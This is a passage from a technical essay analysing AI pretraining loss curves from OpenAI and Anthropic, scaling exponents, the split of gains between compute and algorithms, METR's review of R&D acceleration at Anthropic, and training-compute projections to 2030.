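| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
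| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

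*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Claude's much lower losses therefore don't show that it is better than OpenAI's models. Suppose a token averages four bytes. If Anthropic measured loss in nats per byte, its best model's 0.225 would equal 0.90 nats per token. If it used bits per byte, 0.225 would equal 0.62 nats per token. The first figure is worse than OpenAI's 0.732 and the second is better, even before allowing for the different text.

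Both companies' losses fell noticeably faster in 2026. Between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude's loss fell by about 0.018 a year, or 6% of its starting value. Between April and November 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, or 17%. OpenAI's loss fell at a rate of about 18% a year after February 2026. The close match between the two companies' recent rates may be partly luck, because Anthropic's rate is only about 12% without its unreleased models, and percentages of total loss depend on how much of each test text is unpredictable. Claude's curve bends much less than OpenAI's because Claude's loss had been falling more steadily before the speedup.

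### Equal loss, unequal capability

Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected mainly that models with the same loss can differ enormously in what they can do. The table compares changes in loss with changes in AECI for several pairs of models.

| From | To | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI |
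|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 0.000 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 0.002 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10 |
| o3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | 27.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November internal model | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The most likely reason for the near-zero entries is that the models share a base model or use close variants of one. If so, the first two rows measure the gain from reinforcement learning and other post-training on GPT-4o's base, and that gain is larger than what GPT-4.5 got from a much larger pretraining run. A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

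Pachocki had already acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that reasoning in written steps greatly increases a model's capability without reducing its loss. Loss measures the starting point for post-training, and the two companies disagree about how much limiting that starting point would achieve.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 fit this pattern. OpenAI trained neither as a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. A better base model seems to ensure a minimum level of ability after ordinary post-training, and reinforcement learning can then add a lot more.

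Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models were emerging. OpenAI's loss was then in the middle of its flat stretch. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up to the same degree, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. Anyone who inferred capability from loss alone would therefore have missed the acceleration in 2024 and overestimated the one in 2026.

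The AECI scores favour Claude because Anthropic tested it in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public could use them. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, and the argument about equal loss depends only on those.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their loss look worse if a rule gave them a reason to. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model that customers use. Some developers might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where a measurement after pretraining would miss it.

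That argument is about regulation, but it also matters for reading the curves. If such choices can raise a loss without harming the model, reversing them can lower the loss without improving the model much. The learning rate had already distorted the 2020 scaling law, and readers of OpenAI's graph don't know whether the company lowered the rate in the same way for every model. Details like this could easily produce differences of 0.002 or 0.006, though a fall of 0.115 is harder to explain that way.

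### Dates instead of compute

Both companies plotted loss against time. OpenAI's graph would test a scaling law directly if it had training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and Raschka said he would still love to see that version. With time on the axis, a steep section could mean that OpenAI used far more compute, that its methods improved, or both. Pachocki attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

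Release dates also distort the apparent pace of progress, because a developer may finish pretraining a model months before releasing it, and several releases can share one base model. The three Sonnets in Anthropic's table may all come from one pretraining run, so they don't necessarily show eight months without progress in pretraining. Anthropic's August internal model already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, so the public models also lag behind what the company can do.

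The graph shows that OpenAI's loss fell by another 20% after GPT-4. This rules out the strong claim that pretraining had reached a hard limit at about GPT-4's loss, which no amount of compute or research could lower.

### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki lists this as a weakness and predicts that progress will appear to slow as models approach that floor, even though each small reduction in loss will then bring a larger increase in intelligence. The apparent slowdown follows from any scaling law with a floor. The claim about intelligence is a conjecture, and the pairs of models in the AECI table don't clearly support it.

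The data establish only an upper limit on the floor. A model has reached a loss of 0.732, so the floor must be lower, provided the loss means the same thing for every model. The table shows how the choice of floor changes the size of each step.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Reducible loss removed, GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 | Share of GPT-4's reducible loss left in the internal model |
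|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 65% | 15% |

The published values fit a floor of 0.50 and a floor of 0.70 equally well. OpenAI would have most of the possible improvement still ahead of it in the first case and little in the second, so the graph can't show how much further pretraining can go. The acceleration isn't caused by ignoring the floor, however, because the second step is about three and a half to four times the first on every row.

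The upper limit also shows that the Chinchilla constants fit this text poorly. Under those fits, only 4 to 8% of the loss after a compute-optimal run of GPT-4's size is reducible. On OpenAI's code, at least 20% was reducible, because the internal model has already removed that much. Code probably has less inherent unpredictability than web text, and better training data can bring a model closer to the patterns of a particular codebase. Whatever the reason, the earlier estimate that ten times GPT-4's compute lowers total loss by about 2% should not be applied to OpenAI's curve.

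### The tokenizer

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, increasing the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and a new one splits it into 950. If two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the file equally well, with a total loss of 910 nats, the first has a loss of 0.910 per token and the second has 0.958. The second looks worse only because its total is divided by fewer tokens.

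Measuring in bits per byte avoids this, and Suleyman suggested that companies might need to do so when they compare models:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}\times\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}\times\ln 2}$$

Both models in the example get 0.328.

If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, the flat stretch after GPT-4 is partly an artefact. With 5% fewer tokens for the same text, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 in GPT-4's tokens, an improvement on GPT-4 of about 0.05 rather than the 0.006 shown on the graph. A tokenizer change is much less likely to explain the fall in 2026, since OpenAI would have had to change tokenizer again that year, this time to one with shorter tokens. Suleyman did not mention such a change when he said that MAI-2 and OpenAI's models share a tokenizer.

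### A small sample of code

OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small, according to thezvi. Even so, chance is unlikely to have produced the main features of the graph. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, and the average over a million has a standard error of 0.002. Neighbouring tokens in a program are related, which makes the true error larger, but every model was tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels when comparing models. The fall of 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 is nearly six times the 0.02 error. The difference of 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance.

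The bigger worry is that one company's code is a narrow subject. Raschka cites the proportion of code in the training text as one of the dull decisions that improve pretraining. Raising it will usually lower a model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting history or law. OpenAI and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to raise it in 2025 and 2026, when programming agents had become a major product. By contrast, the test may understate GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o, because its most impressive gains were in recalling facts, which loss on code barely measures.

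The age of a codebase snapshot also affects the comparison, because code uses the libraries and conventions of its time. GPT-4 could not have learned about a library that appeared after its training text was collected, whereas a 2026 model may have been trained on thousands of examples of its use. If the snapshot is recent, part of the fall in loss comes from fresher training text.

OpenAI still had a good reason to use its private code, because it can be fairly sure that the code stayed out of the training set. A second curve on general text would show whether the 2026 fall in loss extended to other kinds of text. Pachocki says such a curve would be informative for comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 with modern models.

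### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, whose estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning were among the most pessimistic of 2025, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible because the test set is small.

The objection is much stronger against the flat stretch than against the rest of the curve. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would hide progress between 2023 and 2025, and so would testing on code while OpenAI was improving other things. Correcting for either would make the curve fall more steadily and reduce the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured.

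The fall in 2026 has better support from two sources outside OpenAI. Microsoft's model reached 0.819 on the same text, and Anthropic's loss fell faster in the same year on different text measured in different units. A flaw in OpenAI's test set could not have affected Anthropic's curve. Both companies may have shifted their training towards code, but that would be a change in training rather than a measurement error. It is therefore reasonable to believe that pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but it is much less certain how slowly it had improved before.

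### An exponent implied by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

Two points on OpenAI's graph can be combined with an outside estimate of compute to give a rough scaling exponent. The calculation is the author's own inference, and OpenAI has published no exponent to compare it with. Let $F$ be the factor by which GPT-4.5's compute exceeded GPT-4's, and let $E$ be the floor. If both models lie on the same curve, $L = E + kC^{-b}$, then

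$$b = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{0.91-E}{0.876-E}\right)}{\log F}.$$

OpenAI's staff described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step, and Ord counts it the same way in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The exponent $b$ rises with the floor $E$, so its highest possible value comes from setting $E$ at 0.732, the loss of the internal model. The fraction is then 0.178 / 0.144, or 1.236, and $b$ is 0.092. GPT-4's loss is known only to two decimal places, and rounding could raise $b$ to about 0.10, which is still below the Chinchilla fits' exponents of 0.154 and 0.178.

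The gap looks significant. With a tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.154 would require a loss floor of about 0.80, and 0.178 would require one of about 0.81, but GPT-6.2's loss is already below both. With an exponent of 0.10, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,000 times the compute, compared with 49 times under the refit.

But the result depends heavily on $F$. Outside estimates of it run from about 3 to 28.

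| Floor | $F = 3$ | $F = 10$ | $F = 28$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.732 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

If GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4's compute, the Chinchilla exponents are possible again, but only if the loss floor is between about 0.69 and 0.72. Pachocki, who expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, evidently thinks the floor may be lower.

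A difference in tokenizers could overturn the result just as easily. If GPT-4.5 and the internal model used a tokenizer that produced 3% fewer tokens than GPT-4's, and OpenAI did not correct for it, the highest possible exponent for a tenfold step would rise from 0.09 to 0.16, or to 0.20 with 5% fewer tokens. The discrepancy is too sensitive to small differences in token count to support a strong conclusion.

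The floor may also differ between generations of models. A model trained mostly on web text might level off above the true floor of a private codebase, however much compute it used, because its training text never covered some of the patterns in the code. OpenAI's methods of 2023 to 2025 could then have had a practical floor of 0.80 on this test, and those of 2026 a lower one. In that case, the internal model's 0.732 would not constrain the floor that applied to GPT-4.5, and the upper limit on the exponent would no longer hold.

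The formula also assumes that both runs were compute-optimal. GPT-4.5's builders said they had become limited by data, so the model may have been too large for its training text, leaving its loss higher than the lowest achievable with the same compute. A better-balanced run would have had a lower loss and implied a higher exponent. Code may also have a different exponent from the web text in DeepMind's experiments.

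Accounting for better methods would move the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenAI had two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its data and training, but the calculation attributes the whole 0.034 fall to compute. If $F$ counts only raw compute and better methods produced half of that fall, the tenfold increase accounts for 0.017, and the highest possible exponent drops to about 0.04.

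## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods

The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic combine the effects of compute, methods and data. To predict the gain from a larger run, a forecaster needs to isolate the part of the fall in loss that came from compute. Better methods probably account for most of Anthropic's speedup since late 2025. But those methods also depended on compute, because developers find them through compute-intensive experiments and some of them work well only in large runs.

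### One loss curve, many explanations

Researchers measure an improvement in methods by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given result. If an old method needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs $2.5\times10^{23}$, the gain is 4. When the gain is the same at every scale, methods and compute simply multiply. Their product is called effective compute, and the scaling law becomes

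$$R = k\,(A\,C)^{-b}$$

where $R$ is the reducible loss, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the combined gain from better methods and data.

Suppose a developer's reducible loss halves while its training compute grows tenfold. Effective compute must have risen by a factor of $2^{1/b}$, where $b$ is the scaling exponent, and whatever the tenfold increase doesn't explain came from methods. Compute's share is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the total rise in effective compute. That share depends heavily on $b$, so the table uses the exponents from both versions of the Chinchilla law and one from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which the MIT group behind the meek models argument measured on small models.

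| Exponent | Origin | Rise in effective compute | Gain from methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | MIT group's small models | 1,700-fold | 170-fold | 31% |
| 0.154 | Chinchilla, published constants | 91-fold | 9-fold | 51% |
| 0.178 | Refit of 2024 | 49-fold | 5-fold | 59% |
| 0.301 | Hypothetical | 10-fold | none | 100% |

The same halving of the loss could therefore reflect a 170-fold improvement in methods or none. Outsiders usually also have to guess how much compute grew. If compute grew threefold rather than tenfold, the estimated gain from methods under the refit rises from 5-fold to 16-fold.

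### Regressions and ablations

One way to estimate $A$ is to fit a formula to many published models, with terms for model size, amount of training text and year of publication. The year term captures any improvement that size and text don't explain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues did this with hundreds of language models and estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

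As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, this estimate is a residual, like the one economists use to measure technological progress. It includes the effects of anything missing from the formula. The estimate is also biased, because developers with more compute tend to have better methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 critique by Whitfill argued that correcting for this bias could cut the estimate about tenfold. Recent models are even harder to analyse because written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

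An ablation is a more direct test. Researchers remove one component from a modern model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. This isolates the component's effect, but it requires training many models, so researchers normally do it at small scale.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the sources of Ho's 22,000-fold gain. They varied a small Transformer's activation function, normalisation, encoding of word order, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most of these changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard in language modelling before 2017. Together, all the changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so combining the results of individual ablations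 can greatly overstate progress.

Published estimates for mixture-of-experts networks, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some improvements grow with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted a power law to each family's reducible loss. The Transformers had a larger exponent. If $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the two exponents, setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain of

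$$f(C) = \text{constant}\times C^{\,1-b_{\text{old}}/b_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old method's scaling exponent is three-quarters of the new one's, for example, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times more compute makes it ten times larger. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But reverting most of the Transformer's later refinements barely changed the exponent.

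Extending these curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which the paper takes as the compute of a notable 2023 model, accounts for much of the missing gain.

| Change | Gain at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
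| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. A developer with only $10^{16}$ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from all the new methods, less than the paper's estimate of 32-fold from ten years of better hardware. Some of the progress that regressions attribute to the passage of time may therefore come from larger training runs. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year on average.

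The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. They show no improvement when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, since the gain over it is a constant factor of 2. The second result seems more sensible, because the developer hasn't invented anything.

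The reconstruction extrapolates very far from results on tiny models. Making the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller alters the total, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They ran no experiments on training data, although they cite an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The full reconstruction is still lower than Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

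The largest item in the table, the switch to the Transformer, can't explain gains made after GPT-4, which was already a Transformer. The study is more useful as a warning that a similar change could look modest in small experiments but bring a much larger gain in a frontier run.

### How much scale-dependence matters from year to year

When a method helps more at larger scale, part of the gain comes from compute and methods jointly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be worth a factor of 3.3. But with only $10^{25}$ FLOP, the new methods would match the old ones at $2.5\times10^{25}$, a factor of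 2.5.

The total improvement is equivalent to ten times more compute in either case. If the company counts the extra compute first, compute contributes a factor of 3, or 48% of the credit. If it counts the new methods first, they contribute a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4 for compute, or 60% of the credit. Both orders are valid, and measuring the two finished models cannot show which one to use.

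Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off an explosion of progress while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. The smaller figure, 2.5, is the relevant one in that situation. He agrees that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for such an explosion, but he expects the effect to be small because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

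The MIT results support Davidson on this. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year while compute grows about fourfold, so the advantage increases roughly as the cube root of compute. Tripling compute would therefore raise even this unusually scale-dependent gain by only about half. The distortion is much larger over eleven years in which compute grew about ten-million-fold. However, Davidson is guessing at how companies do the calculation, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle it.

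*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more extreme possibility, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Even a much better method would then add nothing to capability until the developer had a larger cluster, and it would be meaningless to divide the credit for the gain between compute and methods.

### OpenAI's fall in 2026

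OpenAI attributes its steep fall in loss to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Outsiders can only work out which splits are possible. Using the refit's exponent, getting from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's takes about 8 times as much effective compute if the lowest achievable loss on the test text is 0.50, and nearly 400 times as much if it is 0.70.

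GPT-6.2 Astra's compute is unknown. If it was similar to the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it was between one and 20 times GPT-4.5's. In that case, extra compute could explain all or none of the fall if the lower floor is right, but methods and data must have contributed at least a factor of 19 if the higher floor is right. OpenAI carried out its largest training run in 2026, so compute very likely contributed something.

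### Claude models under $10^{26}$ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used to train Claude. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms but still called compute an important foundation.

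The limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP is only about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and xAI's Grok 3 used more than four times the limit in early 2025. Under the refit, training with five times GPT-4's compute would remove a quarter of the reducible loss. A Claude model from 2026 that stayed below the limit and still led the field must owe a great deal to better methods, data and post-training.

The statement allows for large exceptions, because "most" models could include many small ones and McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model. As with GPT-5, the training totals probably also exclude experiments and the compute used to generate training data with models. McCandlish conceded that publishing the limit hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but it also helped his argument that regulators should not rely on the size of a single training run. Still, a false statement would be risky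 for a newly listed company, and this is the firmest compute figure Anthropic has given.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most likely exception. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the company's internal capabilities index rose about 8 points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

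Anthropic estimated the change in pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at an earlier model, and the result depended mainly on which model it chose. If the lines meet at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If they meet at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

In the model's system card, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved and concluded that earlier AI models had not significantly helped them. It did not publish the details, although it gave outside reviewers more information. But Anthropic was addressing whether people or AI had done the work, and its answer is as consistent with a larger training run planned by human researchers as with a new algorithm.

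Several outsiders suspected a larger training run. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that Mythos had used about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. Training such a model would have taken five times the compute with the same amount of text, or 25 times if Anthropic had increased the text in proportion. Todd thought chance or an unusually large increase in compute was more plausible than a sudden acceleration in research.

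Claude Opus 4.7 gives this view some support. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, yet Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. If a better algorithm had caused the jump and worked equally well at every size, one might expect it to have helped Opus 4.7 too. But the method may have come too late for Opus 4.7, or it may have needed a larger model to be useful.

### METR's review of Anthropic

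METR had much better evidence than these outsiders. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

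METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times.

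METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have grown at its old rate and contributed as much progress each year as before, with the extra progress coming from elsewhere. The table shows what would follow if this happened and total progress doubled, under different assumptions about compute's earlier share.

| Compute's share before | Speedup in everything else | Compute's share afterwards |
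|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 times | 10% |
| 40% | 2.7 times | 20% |
| 80% | 6 times | 40% |

*My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of overall progress, which leaves at most 20 to 40% for training compute. On those figures, compute's share at Anthropic has fallen to 10 to 20%. If training compute instead drove 80% of earlier progress, everything else must have become six times faster within a year, which is hard to accept. The bottom of METR's range is easier to reconcile with that 80% share. If total progress sped up only 1.3 times, everything else needed to become 2.5 times faster, and compute would still provide more than 60% of the total.

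METR guessed that Anthropic's own use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the effect of further automation.

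Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's full report of about 100 pages. In posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR said that the full analysis had estimated how much compute, data and algorithms each contributed to the acceleration. Outsiders would need those estimates to judge returns to compute. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

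The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it had training compute records that outside estimators of Mythos lacked. Its finding about compute therefore deserves more weight than their estimates, even though it rests on trust. The finding and the estimates can also both be right, because one model can be unusually large even if compute overall did not grow unusually fast that year.

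### Compute spent on experiments

Training runs are not a developer's only use of compute for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit because it did not account for the compute that Anthropic spends on testing ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

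If AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas, and the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. When labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

Under the formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress if experiment compute stayed fixed. If experiment compute also doubled, doubling research labour would be enough.

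In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes most progress as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says the speed of this work depends mostly on tools and on the resources for running experiments.

However, Tadepalli's split depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that Anthropic expanded its experiments, which he infers from its incentive to do so rather than from a published figure. Experiments compete for chips with training runs and paying customers, so the company may have expanded them by less than he assumes, which would raise AI's share. The second is the exponent of 0.55, which is disputed. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to make researchers roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. That implies an exponent of about 0.19. If the two exponents still add up to one, AI's part of METR's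 80% drops to 15 percentage points and experiment compute's rises to 65.

Compute used for experiments makes returns to compute harder to measure. On a graph of loss against the FLOP of each final run, the gains from experiments would appear as better methods, even though finding those methods took compute. A developer could therefore be getting good returns on its total compute while the returns to making any single run larger were falling. A better method also reduces the compute needed for every later run, while a larger run improves only one model.

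## What a forecaster can infer as of December 2026

A forecaster has to make six successive estimates to predict the abilities of a developer's future models from its planned compute, and errors in each estimate carry over into the later ones.

| Estimate | Public evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available by 2030 | Power plans, chip supply, the trend in past runs | About 30-fold for the largest run |
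| Share given to one run | Remarks by staff and outside guesses | Severalfold |
| Exponent and floor | Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic, without compute | Exponents of about 0.05 to 0.18; on OpenAI's code, any floor below 0.73 |
| Improvement in methods | Regressions on older models; METR's redacted review of Anthropic | Estimates of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year for earlier years, probably faster in 2026 |
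| Gain from post-training | Index scores of models with equal loss | 10 to 22 points at almost the same loss |
| Abilities at a given loss | OpenAI's account of its past models | Nobody can name the next ability |

The compute estimate is the easiest to check, because a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. Most other estimates depend on records that only the developers have.

### Training runs to 2030

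Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In mid-2026 the largest run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra has probably exceeded that since. If the largest run of 2026 used $10^{27}$ FLOP and growth stayed at fivefold a year, a run would reach $10^{29}$ in mid-2029 and about $6\times10^{29}$ in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave nearly the same estimate in September 2025, projecting that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time.

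A single site may not have enough power for that much compute. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses then under discussion would support runs of $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's compute, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. The fivefold trend exceeds the top of this range by 2030, so staying on it would require linking several sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest single runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

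Chips and money impose similar limits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. If each chip performed $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, four times as many as a GB200, a 120-day run at 40% utilisation would use about $8\times10^{28}$ FLOP. The same paper found that the performance of the leading machines doubles every nine months, which is only 2.5-fold a year. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year must make up the difference by running for longer, using less precise arithmetic or combining machines, none of which can go on for many years.

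Epoch AI thinks investors could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars if AI can automate a significant share of work. Revenue at the leading laboratories has been tripling every year, and at that rate it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. If investors spend less and one company has only 2 to 4 gigawatts for training, Epoch AI's ratios still allow about $2\times10^{28}$ to $2.4\times10^{29}$ FLOP. If a financial disappointment halved the compute, reducible loss would be only 13% higher, even with an exponent of 0.18.

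Under the 2024 refit, a compute-optimal run of $8\times10^{28}$ FLOP would train a model with about 32 trillion parameters on 430 trillion tokens of text. Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole public stock of text is 300 trillion tokens, though it expects synthetic data and other media to fill the gap. The developer would also have to fit the model in the memory of the chips that serve customers and run it at a price people will pay, which OpenAI failed to do with the much smaller GPT-4.5. A developer with enough compute for the run might therefore still choose a smaller model.

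Growth in training compute has to slow at some point after 2030, because a company that has spent $200 billion on one machine can't keep multiplying its budget every year. Its compute would then grow little faster than chips improve, a rate Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.4-fold a year.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress within 12 months, according to its report as quoted by thezvi. METR was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

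### A hundredfold increase from GPT-6.2

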